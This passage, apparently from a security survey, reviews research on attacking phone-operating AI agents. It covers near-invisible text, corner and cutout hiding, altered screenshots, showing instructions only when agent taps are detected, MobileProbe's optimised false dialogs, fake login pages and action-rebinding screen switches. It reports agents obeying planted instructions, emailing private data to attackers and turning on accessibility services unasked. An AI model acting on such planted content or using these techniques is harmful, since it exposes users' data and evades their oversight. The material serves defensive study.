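| A saved screenshot | The file changes, but the display does not | Access to shared storage |

In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested faint text, hidden corners and altered screenshots on five open-source frameworks: AppAgent, AppAgentX, Mobile-Agent-v3, Open-AutoGLM and MobA. They used two unrooted phones, a Google Pixel 4 with Android 14 and a Motorola Moto G100 with Android 15, and ran each attack 20 times per agent. Each framework used the model its developers recommended, except that GPT-4o replaced the retired GPT-4V, and Qwen3-VL replaced GUI-Owl, which no hosted service offered.

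### Text too faint to notice

In this attack, the malicious app displays almost transparent text in a pass-through overlay. On a white background, black text at 2 per cent opacity lowers a pixel's value from 255 to 250. A person can easily overlook this difference, but it remains in the screenshot that the model receives.

Zhang and colleagues displayed a harmless sentence at opacities from 2 to 20 per cent and checked whether six models could read it. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GLM-4V read it in every trial at every opacity. At 2 per cent, Qwen3-VL-Plus read it in 19 of 20 trials and AutoGLM-Phone, a much smaller model, in 18.

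These figures measure only whether the models read the sentence, because it did not ask them to do anything. A model that reads a faint instruction may still ignore it, as it may ignore a clearly visible one.

The reading rates may also depend on text size. *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad* (2026) found that models go from reading a word poorly to reading it well over a narrow range of contrast, which varies with the model and the font size. A model might therefore miss a faint sentence in small type but read the same sentence in large type.

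Zhang and colleagues describe text below about 5 per cent opacity as invisible to people. They base this on earlier research into human vision and did not test it on anyone. Eye tests suggest that "invisible" is too strong. The Pelli-Robson chart, a standard test of contrast vision, shows letters that fade gradually into the background. A score of 2.0 is normal, according to *Assessing the impact of glazing and window shade systems on view clarity*. The score is the logarithm of one divided by the contrast, as *Cross-sectional associations between multisensory impairment and brain volumes in older adults* explains. A score of 2.0 therefore corresponds to a contrast of 1 per cent:

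log₁₀(1 ÷ 0.01) = 2

Black text at 2 per cent opacity on white has more contrast than that, so a person with normal vision should be able to see it if the letters are large enough. The letters on the chart are 4.9 centimetres high and viewed from a metre away. A letter on a phone held at 35 centimetres would have to be about 1.7 centimetres high to look as large, which is several times the size of ordinary text. People taking an eye test also know that there are letters to find.

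Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Differently*, tested whether people notice faint text on a screen without being told to look for it. The text differed from its background by 12 steps out of 255, about the same as black text at 5 per cent opacity on white. None of the 186 people who saw screenshots containing the text mentioned it, though some reported other oddities, such as a missing back button.

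When the researchers then told participants where to look, 37.1 per cent still could not see the text, and another 21.5 per cent could see it only after zooming in or turning up the brightness. The remaining 41 per cent or so could apparently see it without doing either. Nine other people used the altered app on their own phones. None noticed the text while completing a task, and only two could faintly see it once they knew where it was. Many people can therefore see text at this contrast if they look for it, but a user supervising an agent has no reason to do so.

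### Whether agents act on hidden text

Li and colleagues also measured what agents do after receiving hidden text. They altered 13 open-source apps by adding a decoy button and messages meant to make an agent tap it. The messages were fixed before the apps were installed, so the attacker did not need to know the user's request or when an agent would be running. The altered apps needed no overlay permission, because everything appeared in their own windows.

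The test covered 546 tasks, five agents and three models. An attack succeeded on a task if the agent tapped the decoy within five steps in at least two of three runs. On average, this happened in 67.2 per cent of tasks. But three of the agents, DroidBot-GPT, AutoDroid and T3A, read only text from the accessibility tree, so the faintness of the lettering did not affect their results.

For AppAgent, the only agent that relied on screenshots alone, the researchers wrote the messages in faint text at the top of the screen and put the decoy where the camera would partly hide it. AppAgent tapped the decoy in 56.2 to 84.2 per cent of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of task. In a separate comparison, removing one of the two faint messages lowered its rate from 62.1 to 50.9 per cent, so the agent was responding at least partly to the text. M3A, which uses both screenshots and the tree,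 tapped the decoy in 75.0 to 98.5 per cent of tasks.

These results show that agents will act on text that people overlook, but not how often they would carry out a harmful instruction delivered this way. The decoy did nothing, and tapping a button presented as part of the app departs less from the user's request than sending private data to a stranger.

Messages claiming that the app was not ready, or that the agent had to complete another step first, misled agents in 42.3 per cent of tasks before the researchers refined the wording. Messages offering a shortcut did so in 21.4 per cent, and those recommending the decoy as safer or more popular in 11.7 per cent. In the desktop experiments with pop-ups, attacks worked much better when the text mentioned the user's task. A false prerequisite does not need to mention the task, because it seems relevant to anything the user might want to do in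 the app.

More reasoning made the problem worse in one test. AutoDroid, running on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, tapped the decoy in 43.3 per cent of supported tasks at the lowest reasoning setting and 79.1 per cent at the highest. Li and colleagues suggest that a model that reasons for longer may repeatedly return to the planted text and treat it as further evidence. AutoDroid gets its text from the tree, so more reasoning may not have the same effect when the planted text is faint text in a screenshot.

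Attacks that used faint text sometimes failed. When an attack on a screenshot agent worked on a prepared image but not in the running app, the most common reason was that the model had not recognised the text. Gemma 4 E4B, a small model, often ignored faint text, possibly because shrinking or compressing the screenshot had blurred the letters.

### Corners, cutouts and hidden entries

A screenshot is rectangular, but many phone displays have rounded corners. Android composes a full rectangle, and the shape of the display hides the pixels at its corners. An app can ask Android for the radius of the corners, which helps honest developers keep buttons away from them. If the radius is *R* and the text is a distance *y* below the top edge, the hidden strip at that height has a width of

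*R* − √(*R*² − (*R* − *y*)²)

On the Pixel 4, the corner radius is 132 pixels. Twelve pixels below the top edge, the hidden strip is 132 − √(132² − 120²), or about 77 pixels, wide. This is 7 per cent of the screen's width, enough for a short phrase in tiny letters. All five agents that Zhang and colleagues tested recognised a harmless command in this space, on displays with corner radii from 80 to 150 pixels. As with the faint text, the test counted recognising the words as success. The words would appear in a screenshot, but someone examining the phone would not see them at any brightness.

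A cutout is a gap in the display for the front camera or another sensor. Screenshots can also include the pixels behind it. The decoy in Li's experiments used this space, but the attack depends on the phone's design and on whether the app is allowed to draw around the camera.

The accessibility tree includes descriptions that screen readers use but Android never draws. These can also carry an attacker's text, such as the hidden instructions that misled agents in tests by Deivasigamani and colleagues. Li and colleagues added decoy buttons that were too small for most people to notice but still appeared in the tree with full labels. Agents that read only the tree tapped these decoys in 33.3 to 98.1 per cent of tasks.

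### Screenshots altered before the agent loads them

A malicious app has about a fifth of a second, on average, to alter a saved screenshot before the computer collects the file. This attack's high success rates again measured whether the model read a harmless sentence added to the image.

An attacker can make the text in these altered files more visible than text on the display, because the user normally never sees the files. But some agents keep their screenshots, and someone who later investigates a mistake might find the added words. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tried hiding text by changing an image's colour but not its brightness, since people are much less sensitive to small changes in colour. GPT-4o could read text that differed from its surroundings by one step out of 255. When the researchers changed only one of the two colour components, AutoGLM needed a difference of at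 least 11 steps to read the text reliably.

The researchers suggest that an attacker could extend the attack by sending such a picture through a messaging app, without installing anything on the victim's phone, but they do not report testing it. Messaging apps often compress pictures, which tends to remove fine colour detail, so the hidden text might not survive.

These flaws, including the one that let on-screen text lead to commands on the connected computer, were difficult to report. Zhang and colleagues contacted companies including Tencent and Alibaba, but the affected agents were open-source projects that did not clearly fall within the companies' security programmes and had no private channels for reporting flaws. The researchers sent reports through public contacts and outside reporting services, and allowed 90 days before publication where they could. They released a demonstration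 app with harmless text and withheld working attack tools.

### Content that appears only for an agent

An app can also show an instruction in readable text if it waits until an agent is using the phone. To do this, it has to distinguish an agent's taps from a person's.

Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Turing Test on Screen*, recorded people and agents using 21 apps. Most human taps lasted 0.05 to 0.10 seconds, while agents' taps lasted almost no time. People's swipes curved and varied in speed, while agents' swipes were straight. Agents also paused much longer between actions, typically 5 to 10 seconds for UI-TARS and 50 to 80 seconds for Mobile-Agent-E. In tests on social media apps, ordinary classification software distinguished agents from people with at least 98 per cent accuracy.

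Zhu and colleagues wanted agents to pass as human, because platforms such as WeChat had begun blocking ByteDance's Doubao phone assistant. Their research was not about malicious apps, but such an app can observe the same differences in its own window without any permission.

Ding, Yang and colleagues (2025) used this principle to build an attack in *Practical and Stealthy Touch-Guided Jailbreak Attacks on Deployed Mobile Vision-Language Agents*. A touchscreen normally reports the size and pressure of each contact, but both values are close to zero for taps sent through ADB because no finger is involved. When the researchers' app received such a tap, it displayed an instruction in its own window. In their tests, the app recognised every ADB tap and never mistook a person's tap for one.

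The three test apps were a messenger, a notebook and a controller for smart-home devices. In one example, an agent using a malicious app read the planted text and then emailed the user's private information to the attacker from an account that the agent could access but the app could not.

The researchers tested 40 instructions on Mobile-Agent-E with six different models. Twenty-four were openly harmful, and 16 looked harmless but would still have served the attacker if followed. The table shows how often the agent included an instruction in its plan and how often it carried it out.

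| Model | In the plan, all 40 | Carried out, all 40 | Carried out, 16 harmless-looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 95.0% | 82.5% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 75.0% | 87.5% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 52.5% | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.5% | 25.0% | 56.3% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 87.5% | 25.0% | 31.3% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 95.0% | 5.0% | 6.3% |

Qwen-VL-Max accepted almost every instruction but completed only two of the 40. Ding and colleagues attribute such gaps to weaker models failing to find the right button or use the phone's functions correctly, so the low completion rate is a sign of limited ability rather than caution.

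Claude 3.5 Sonnet planned to follow only 8.3 per cent of the openly harmful instructions but 81.3 per cent of the harmless-looking ones. An attacker who wants a message sent or a file shared can usually phrase the request in ordinary terms, so the results for harmless-looking instructions are more relevant here. The overall rates also depend on a technique that Ding and colleagues used to get openly harmful requests past the models' safety filters.

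The study used only one agent framework, and all six models it tested are much older than the leading models of late 2026. Its method of recognising agents is also specific to ADB. Agents with system rights can produce touches that closely resemble a person's, and an agent that clicks through an accessibility service may produce no touch at all. Long pauses are harder to disguise, because the model needs time to choose each action.

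The text in this attack is hidden only because people rarely use the app when it appears. In the researchers' example, the text stayed on screen for about half a minute, and a user looking at the phone then could read it. A store reviewer testing the app by hand would probably never see it.

Qian and colleagues suggest that an attacker could also look for signs that nobody is watching, such as a phone that has not moved for some time. An app that guessed correctly would not need to hide its instructions.

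### What invisibility adds to an attack

Hidden text gives an attacker more time. An obvious pop-up has to appear at the right moment, or the user will close it and perhaps remove the app. Faint text can stay on the screen all day, so the app does not need to know when the agent will start. The agent may also read the instruction at every step of a task.

A hidden instruction also makes supervision less useful, but the user can still see what the agent does next. If an agent that is supposed to be ordering groceries opens the email app, a watching user can stop it. The user is less likely to notice a wrong tap within the expected app, such as a tap on Li's decoy. Even a user who sees the mistake may blame the agent and leave the malicious app installed.

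People are unreliable supervisors even when the text is visible. In *The Obvious Invisible Threat*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested six agents and 39 people on 234 web pages designed to mislead them. The agents were highly vulnerable, but people also fell for many of the attacks. One method placed harmful instructions in privacy policies and terms of service. The study found that agents act on such text without considering how prominent or relevant it is. People tend to skip fine print, so an attacker who can use it gains less from making the instructions invisible.

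Hiding an instruction from the user does not make it more convincing to the model, which still has to accept it as part of its task. Any training that helps the model reject a visible instruction should also help it reject a faint one. No published experiment appears to have given the same agent the same instruction in both faint and ordinary text, so it is unclear whether faintness changes how often agents comply.

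### What people see and agents miss

A malicious app could also show the user something that the agent cannot see, by marking an overlay as secure, as banks do with their own windows, to keep its content out of the agent's screenshots. The overlay might display a false message that the task is going well. Depending on how the agent captures the screen, the overlay might appear to it as a blank area, which could disrupt its work. No published study appears to have tested this on phone agents.

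An agent that reads only the accessibility tree can miss anything an app draws as a picture, including a warning that is obvious to the user. An agent that works on a separate virtual display may miss overlays on the phone's main display, and would then be protected from any instructions in them.

Models can also fail to read text that is present in their screenshots. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026) tested 300 images containing two layers of text, one formed by outlines and the other by shading. Ten people each viewed a portion of the images at full size and read both layers completely in 96 per cent of them, while the models read only one layer. When the researchers shrank the images to 64 pixels across, people could no longer read any of the outlined text but still read 98.7 per cent of the shaded text. A user and an agent can therefore read different text in the same image, even when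 the display and the screenshot both show the whole image.

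## False screens and dialogs in the malicious app's own window

An app needs no permission to mislead an agent inside its own window, because Android does not check what the app draws there. Android's touch rules do not prevent this either, since the agent's tap goes straight to the app.

A malicious app can use this freedom to show a dialog that poses as a request from Android or a trusted app, or to fill the display with a copy of another app's login page. It can also copy another app's name and icon so that the agent opens the malicious app by mistake, as three agents did in every trial by Wu and colleagues.

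A copied icon misleads the agent about which app it is opening, and a false login page misleads it about which app will receive the password. A false dialog can work even when the agent is in the app it meant to open, if that app is a repackaged copy. In that case, knowing which app owns the window would not reveal the deception.

Jin and colleagues left copied icons out of their experiments because a copied icon affects only which app the agent chooses and opens. But once the agent has opened the wrong app, the attacker controls every screen in it. Wu's trials ended on a harmless test page, so they don't show whether the agents would then have entered a password.

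### A search for dialogs that work

The most detailed measurements of false dialogs come from *MobileProbe*, a testing system that Jin and colleagues described in November 2026 in a paper accepted for the 2027 NDSS security symposium. They tested the dialogs in four apps that people might install in a repackaged version, such as one without advertisements: the social network Mastodon, the workplace chat app Mattermost, a shopping app and a maps app. There were 39 test cases with false dialogs and another 44 with malicious text in ordinary content.

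For each case, *MobileProbe* first records how the agent carries out the user's task without interference. A language model then selects the most promising screen for an attack, based on how the screen relates to the attacker's goal, whether the agent is about to take a consequential step there, and how close the agent's reasoning already is to what the attacker wants.

The system next writes dialogs that create urgency, claim authority, or offer a helpful suggestion. It discards those that look out of place, tries the rest on the running agent, and rewrites the best ones based on how the agent responds. The search stops when an attack succeeds or after 15 live tests.

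Across all 83 cases, attacks succeeded 85.1 per cent of the time against an agent using Gemini 3.1 Pro alone, and 86.3 per cent against one that paired it with UI-Ins-7B, a small model that locates items on the screen. The rate was also 85.1 per cent against a third agent, which used GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, a model small enough to run on a phone. The table gives the rates for false dialogs alone and compares *MobileProbe* with other ways of writing the dialogs. PAIR and Genesis, which Jin and colleagues adapted for phones, are earlier systems that also improve their attacks over repeated attempts.

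| Source of the dialog | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro with UI-Ins-7B | GUI-Owl-1.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template from *GhostEI-Bench* | 2.6% | 5.1% | 27.4% |
| One attempt by a language model | 8.5% | 5.1% | 16.2% |
| Adapted Genesis | 57.3% | 51.3% | 81.2% |
| Adapted PAIR | 59.8% | 70.1% | 83.8% |
| *MobileProbe* | 88.9% | 95.7% | 92.3% |

The two Gemini agents did not press "Accept" on every box that appeared, as the low success rates for templates and single attempts show. The templates came from the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, and Jin and colleagues think they failed mainly because they fit the new apps and tasks poorly. GUI-Owl accepted the templates much more often, which suggests that a small model may be less discriminating.

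*MobileProbe*'s own rates describe a worst case. They show that an attacker who can keep testing and rewriting will usually find a dialog that works, but not how often an agent would accept the first false dialog it meets. Repetition alone makes a large difference. If each attempt had an 8.5 per cent chance of success, and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be

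1 − (1 − 0.085)¹⁵ = 74%

Some cases are harder than others, so blind repetition would probably achieve less than this. When the researchers removed the rewriting, the success rate against Gemini 3.1 Pro across dialogs and text fell from 85.1 to 28.5 per cent.

An attacker could run such a search in advance and put the finished dialog in a repackaged app, but would have to predict the particular user's task that the search starts from. Li and colleagues tested their fixed messages on requests they had not used to develop them, which is closer to what an agent would ordinarily encounter. Their attacks worked less often than *MobileProbe*'s but still misled agents in about two-thirds of tasks, even when the user asked for something the app could not do. The two studies are not directly comparable, because Li's attacks did not use dialogs.

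### What a tap on "Accept" gives the attacker

*MobileProbe* counted a false dialog as successful if the agent tapped "Accept" once. A helper app on the emulated phone drew each dialog and recorded the tap, so the four apps did not have to be repackaged. For malicious text, the paper generally checked whether the agent had achieved the attacker's goal, such as sending a message or changing data. The text attacks succeeded in 78.0 to 81.8 per cent of cases, and the higher rates for dialogs may partly reflect the easier test.

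A tap in the attacker's own window may also achieve very little. In one of Jin's examples, the user asks the agent to create a Mastodon filter from a list of keywords in a file. A false dialog reports that the import is complete and suggests another keyword, which the agent accepts. But if the user has logged in to a repackaged Mastodon app, the app could probably add the keyword itself. A tap on a copy of Android's permission dialog grants no permission, because only the malicious app receives the tap.

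The attacker gains more when the agent brings in information from outside the app. In another example, the user asks the agent to email a contract to the legal department and confirm on Mattermost that it was sent. A false verification dialog in Mattermost contains an instruction to send the contract's tracking code to an unauthorised account. Mattermost cannot read the user's email, but the agent can copy the code from one app to the other. Attacks using dialogs or text succeeded in 89.4 to 92.2 per cent of cases involving several apps, compared with 75.9 to 82.4 per cent of those confined to one.

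The user may see no sign of such an attack, because the agent can do what the attacker wants and still finish its task. After a successful attack on the confidentiality or integrity of the user's data, Gemini 3.1 Pro still completed 68.1 per cent of the tasks it could normally complete. GUI-Owl, the less capable agent, completed 46.4 per cent, so attacks on it were more likely to leave a visible sign.

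Ten people rated a sample of successful dialogs without knowing that they were attacks. On a scale of one to five, the dialogs averaged 4.7 for looking authentic but 3.4 for requesting a plausible action. An attacker can easily copy a genuine dialog's appearance, but has more trouble making the request seem reasonable.

### A login page at the expected moment

Zhang and colleagues published a false-login test in July 2026. They told each agent to log in to WeChat, and their copy of the login page appeared within 50 milliseconds of the app opening. The attacker didn't need to make an unusual request, because logging in was already the agent's task. The researchers counted a trial as successful if the agent tried to enter the user's credentials on the false page, and all five agents did so in every trial. In the full attack, the false page then closes to reveal the real WeChat, so the user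 has little to notice.

The false page was an ordinary screen in the malicious app, so showing it did not require the overlay permission. But the app used an accessibility service to time the page's appearance, so the perfect success rate does not apply to an app without permissions. Such an app would need another way to appear at the right moment. It might use a copied icon, or task hijacking on a phone that is still vulnerable to it.

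The test also made the false page easy to accept, because the agent had instructions to log in and a login page appeared when it expected one. Typing the password would have been correct on the real page. The result shows that the agents could not tell a good copy from the original, but it does not show that they would enter a password on a login page that interrupted an unrelated task. The attack also works only if the user has given the agent the password.

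*LoginTrap* (2026), a study of phishing attacks on web agents, notes that password managers must decide when and where to release a password. A phone agent has to make the same decision, often from a screenshot alone.

### When a dishonest request becomes a prompt injection

Apps often have good reasons to ask for agreement. A shop may need the customer to accept a delivery charge, and a maps app may need the phone's location to plan a route. An agent that rejected every on-screen request would fail many ordinary tasks. *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark for agent security, has tasks that include helpful instructions the agent encounters along the way, so it can't reward blanket refusal.

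Researchers draw the line between acceptable requests and attacks in different places, partly because they assume different attackers. *MIRAGE* (2026) considers only attackers who control ordinary user-generated content and cannot modify the app. This restriction suits a study of malicious posts and messages, but it excludes hostile apps, such as one whose developer adds a false dialog.

In *MobileWorldSafety*, Chen and colleagues also assume that the attacker controls only content, but they define an attack as content that leads the agent into risky behaviour deviating from the user's intent. That definition could equally cover a dialog from the app's developer. Jin and colleagues allow for a hostile app and give each attack a goal that clearly benefits the attacker. This works for designing an experiment, but an agent facing a dialog can't tell who would benefit from it.

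*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) examines a related problem with skills, which are packages of instructions that people add to AI agents. It treats harmful instructions from a skill's own author as prompt injection. Distinguishing them from legitimate instructions requires knowing what the skill is supposed to do, and its description is often too vague to make that clear. The same applies to apps, since a request for the user's location makes sense in a maps app but is suspicious in a calculator.

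*The Devil is in the Context* (2026), which classifies prompt injections, points out that trusting a source, such as an app, does not authorise every instruction it contains. Deivasigamani and colleagues propose stricter security goals, under which agents treat app content as untrusted data unless the user has authorised it as a source of instructions, and take only actions necessary for the user's request. An agent following these goals could still accept an app's location request, but only if the route requires it.

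*On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most useful rule for dialogs, which is that third-party content may provide information and guidance for a task but cannot authorise a departure from what the user asked. By this rule, the extra Mastodon keyword is an injection even if it would improve the filter, because the user wanted only the keywords in the file. A maps app that requests the user's location for a route and secretly sells it is dishonest, but an agent that grants the request is still carrying out its user's task.

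The rule is harder to apply when an app lies about what the task requires. If Mattermost really needed the tracking code to verify delivery of the contract, sending it might be part of the task. The user didn't mention verification, so the agent can't tell whether the requirement is real by comparing the dialog with the user's request. It has to find out another way or ask the user. This may help explain why false prerequisites were the most effective kind of message in Li's experiments.

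Gong and colleagues also found that models are more vulnerable to small departures from a task than to obvious ones. In one example, a user wants an announcement for a workshop that starts at 10 a.m. A planted instruction to change the time to 11 a.m. leaves the rest of the announcement intact, whereas an instruction to print an unrelated word departs from the task entirely. The researchers tested seven models on language tasks, with three attacks per task. Attacks aimed at plausible but incorrect answers succeeded on 9.3 to 35.8 percentage points more tasks than attacks with fixed targets. For Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, the success rate rose from 3.2 to 36.7 per cent. These were not phone tasks, but the same weakness would make a false dialog more likely to succeed if it fitted the user's task and changed one detail.

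Researchers also differ in how they classify false login pages. *LoginTrap* calls its phishing attacks a form of indirect prompt injection, while *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* describes credential phishing as a failure to verify that an interface is authentic. The second description fits Zhang's test better, because the agent followed its user's instruction to log in but did so in the wrong app. If the false page had also contained an instruction to enter the user's bank password, that instruction would have been a prompt injection. A model trained to reject instructions outside its task might refuse to enter the bank password but still type the WeChat password into the false page.

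## Screens that change between the agent's look and its tap

An agent can read a genuine screen correctly, choose the right button and still do something its user never asked for, because the tap goes to a position on the screen and something else may be there by the time it lands. The look-to-tap gap is the time between when the agent captures the screen and when its tap lands. Most of that time goes to running the model to choose an action, and a typical agent does not capture the screen again until after the tap.

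Software engineers call this kind of fault time-of-check to time-of-use, an old problem in file systems. A program with special rights checks that a user may open a file, then opens it by name. An attacker who swaps the file between these steps can make the program open one the user has no right to see. The name stays the same but now refers to a different file, just as the coordinates of a phone agent's tap stay the same when the screen changes.

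Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, define the fault for agents that operate web browsers, and their definition also fits phones. Let *s*₁ be the state of the screen when the agent captures it and *s*₂ its state when the agent's action *a* arrives. Bind(*a*, *s*) is the element that the action refers to in state *s*. The fault occurs when

*s*₁ ≠ *s*₂ and Bind(*a*, *s*₁) ≠ Bind(*a*, *s*₂)

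When only the clock in the status bar changes, the tap still reaches the send button and the change does no harm. But if an incoming call replaces the chat, the tap may answer the call.

The example of the incoming call comes from *Zero-Permission Manipulation* (Qian, Qian and colleagues, 2026) and involves no attacker. Jiang and colleagues describe a similar accident on the Forbes home page, where an advertisement loads late and covers the spot an agent has already decided to click. They tested ten open-source browser agents and found the fault widespread among them.

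### A correct decision in the wrong app

Qian and colleagues turned this accident into an attack they call action rebinding. Their paper appeared in January 2026 and was accepted at the security conference CCS 2026. A malicious app shows the agent a harmless screen with an obvious button to press. While the model processes that screen, the app brings another app to the front with a sensitive button in the same place, and the agent's tap presses that button instead.

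Prompt injection corrupts the agent's reasoning, so it decides to do something its user did not ask for. In the basic form of action rebinding, the agent reasons correctly about the screen it saw, but the screen changes before it taps, so the tap has an effect it did not intend. A filter that searches the screenshot for suspicious instructions finds none, and the model's explanation of its choice gives a sensible reason for pressing the button. Training a model to resist planted text does not help either, because the attack does not depend on any.

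The transparent overlays described earlier and AgentScan's last-moment pop-ups also divert a correctly chosen tap, but to the attacker's own window. Action rebinding sends the tap to a real messaging or shopping app, which accepts it as a genuine command, so a single tap is much more useful to the attacker.

### One tap on a timeline

Qian and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to write a short note in a notes app that works but is malicious. The table uses a gap of 11 seconds, close to the average for Droidrun, one of the agents they tested.

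| Time | What the agent does | What is on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Captures the screen | The notes app, with a button for a new note |
| 0 to 11 seconds | The model decides to tap that button | At some point, the notes app opens a shopping app whose purchase button is in the same place |
| 11 seconds | Sends the tap to the chosen position | The shopping app, which treats the tap as a purchase |
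| Afterwards | Captures the screen again | The shopping app, which the agent did not expect |

The example is simplified, since a purchase took several redirected taps in the experiments.

The switch has to happen after the screenshot and before the tap. If it happens too early, the screenshot shows the shopping app and the model may notice that something is wrong. If it happens too late, the tap creates a new note, as the user wanted, and the attacker only misses an opportunity.

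To line up the buttons and choose a moment, the attacker needs to know the shopping app's layout on that kind of phone and the agent's usual speed. Qian and colleagues assume that the attacker can learn both in advance by running the agent on a similar device. They found that the gap between each agent's look and its tap was fairly stable across tasks. MobiAgent's average, for example, stayed between 5.50 and 5.58 seconds across three tasks. The attack would be harder for someone who doesn't know which agent or phone the victim uses.

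### Why Android allows the switch

The attack needs no overlay because the two apps are never on the screen together. The shopping app fills the display in its own ordinary window, so Android's touch rules do not apply. TapTrap had to make the new screen almost transparent so that a person would not notice it, but this attack does not need to hide the new screen because the agent is not looking when it appears.

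The malicious app also does not need permission to take the harmful action itself. To send a text message, it opens the phone's messaging app, which already has that permission, and the agent presses the send button.

Android's limits on opening screens from the background do not prevent this. Google's Android Developers site lists an exception for any app that has a visible window, which includes the notes app while the agent is using it. Google has good reasons for the exception, since apps often open one another at the user's request, as when a restaurant app opens a map.

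For apps built for Android 17 or later, newer rules further restrict which app may change the screen. Only the app whose screen is at the top of a task can add another screen to that task, and only the app at the top of the foreground task can start a new task or bring a different one forward. Google wrote these rules to stop an app from inserting a false screen into another app's task. The malicious notes app satisfies the rules because it is at the top of the foreground task when it makes the switch.

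These rules limit which apps can carry out the attack. A malicious app in the background normally cannot bring another app forward unless it has the overlay permission or another exemption. Without one, the agent has to be using the malicious app when the attack begins, usually because the user named that app in the request. Someone who installs a free notes app and never sends an agent to it is at much less risk.

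### Six agents and fifteen tasks

Qian and colleagues added their attack to an open-source app and tested it on six agents, mostly on a Pixel phone with Android 15. AutoGLM used its own nine-billion-parameter model, and the agents that allowed a choice of model used Qwen3-VL-Plus. The 15 tasks included sending a text message, installing an app, sharing a photo, deleting all files and buying something online.

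| Agent | Average gap, in seconds | Tasks hijacked, of 15 | Unexpected confirmation accepted, of 10 | Same confirmation accepted after preparation, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile-Agent-v3 | 10.96–15.43 | 15 | 0 | 3 |
| Droidrun | 10.95–11.98 | 15 | 0 | 8 |
| mobile-use | 9.90–11.19 | 14 | 1 | 4 |
| AppAgent | not reported | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| MobiAgent | 5.50–5.58 | 13 | 0 | 6 |
| AutoGLM | 4.18–5.18 | 13 | 0 | 10 |

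The gaps are averages over ten runs of each of three tasks and cover only five of the six agents. The researchers hijacked every agent on at least ten tasks. Neither mobile-use nor MobiAgent could attempt the online purchase. The attack worked on every task that mobile-use supported and on all but one of those that MobiAgent supported.

Eight of the tasks needed only one redirected tap, including sending a text message, taking a photo and turning on a VPN. The attack succeeded on all eight with every agent, except that AutoGLM did not uninstall an app. Qian and colleagues report a 100 per cent success rate for single redirected taps, but this measures only whether the tap landed where they wanted it, not any further steps a task might need. For whole tasks, they recorded whether the attack could succeed, but not how often.

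Their conclusion that the fault lies in the agents' shared design is convincing, because the six differ considerably in how they read the screen. Droidrun and AppAgent, for example, pick an element from the accessibility tree instead of guessing a position from a picture. But both then tap the coordinates of the element's centre, so the tap lands on whatever has moved there.

None of the 67 scanners on VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products, flagged the app, and neither did any of the 48 on VirSCAN, a similar service. Scanners look largely for known malware and harmful code, and this app only opens other apps, as many legitimate apps do. Two other tools detected that it could open the messaging app. Hybrid Analysis called this suspicious but rated the app clean, and MobSF rated it a low risk.

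MobSF also classified the app's request to post notifications as dangerous, so the paper's description of an attacker with "zero dangerous permissions" needs qualifying. A single redirected tap does not require notifications, but some of the longer attacks rely on them.

### Confirmation dialogs and the return of persuasion

Many apps show a confirmation dialog before they delete files or remove another app. This gives an agent a chance to recover, because it captures a new screen after its redirected tap and can read the dialog. In the experiments with an unprepared attack, agents refused to confirm an unexpected dialog about deleting files in 59 of 60 trials.

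Qian and colleagues then changed the screen the agent saw before the switch, so that deleting files looked like routine maintenance. The six agents now accepted the same dialog in 34 of 60 trials (57 per cent). Only AutoGLM accepted it in every trial, which is the upper figure in the abstract's "from 0% to up to 100%". Mobile-Agent-v3 and AppAgent each accepted it in three of ten trials.

The researchers distinguish this preparation from prompt injection because, they argue, it leaves the agent's original goal in place and uses only harmless-looking text to make the dialog seem consistent with what came before. Their logs make this distinction doubtful. The user had asked for a note, yet one agent explained that it needed to delete the cached files "as instructed", and the only source of that instruction was the malicious app's screen. Gong and colleagues propose that third-party content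 cannot authorise a departure from the user's request, and by that rule this is a prompt injection.

The attack therefore works without any mistake by the model only until the first unexpected dialog appears. After that, the attacker also has to mislead the model. A model that was better at judging whether a note could require deleting files would probably have refused more often.

### How an agent's persistence helps the attacker

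An agent that lands in the wrong app usually tries to return to its task. Developers build in this behaviour so that the agent can recover from the many interruptions on a phone. During action rebinding, the agent therefore returns to the malicious app, which can show a new screen and redirect another tap. Android keeps the other app as the agent left it, with its menus and dialogs still open, so the next tap can continue from there. The researchers chose apps known to preserve their state in this way; an app that started afresh each time would interrupt the sequence of taps.

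Mobile-Agent-v3, Droidrun and MobiAgent returned to the malicious app every time, while mobile-use and AutoGLM did so in only 45.7 per cent of cases. Mobile-use and AutoGLM tend to press a back button, which does not always lead to the previous app. The malicious app can bring such agents back by posting a notification that covers the back button, so that the agent's tap opens the notification and returns it to the malicious app.

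This method caused some of the failures in the table. AppAgent can tap only elements in the foreground app's accessibility tree, which does not include notifications. Five of the seven tasks that needed several redirected taps failed on AppAgent. On the Pixel, the notification also covered the delete button that the attacker wanted MobiAgent and AutoGLM to press.

A helpful agent may even complete the attack itself. When the malicious app opened Android's accessibility settings, agents often turned on its accessibility service, apparently because they assumed that the notes app needed it. Qian and colleagues do not give a rate for this. If it happens with any regularity, it is among their most serious findings, since an app that began with no special access could then read and operate every other app. If the app came from outside a store, Android's restricted settings would require another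 approval first.

Some developers restrict an agent to a list of named apps, but this precaution can also help an attacker. Qian and colleagues found that a restricted agent treated the sudden appearance of another app as an error and reopened the malicious app directly, without looking around first. This made the next step of the attack more predictable, though they give no figures for the effect. The restriction in their test influenced what the model chose to do after the redirected tap had already landed. Software that checked the foreground app before each tap would be a different kind of restriction.

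The other precaution is to make the agent reason for longer before it acts. The paper states that these forced delays widen the gap and make attacks more reliable, but it reports no experiment comparing different delays. The claim is plausible for a very fast agent, because a longer gap lets the attacker time the change less precisely. It matters less for the agents in this study, since even AutoGLM's gap of four to five seconds was long enough for every single redirected tap.

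### The same fault on desktop computers

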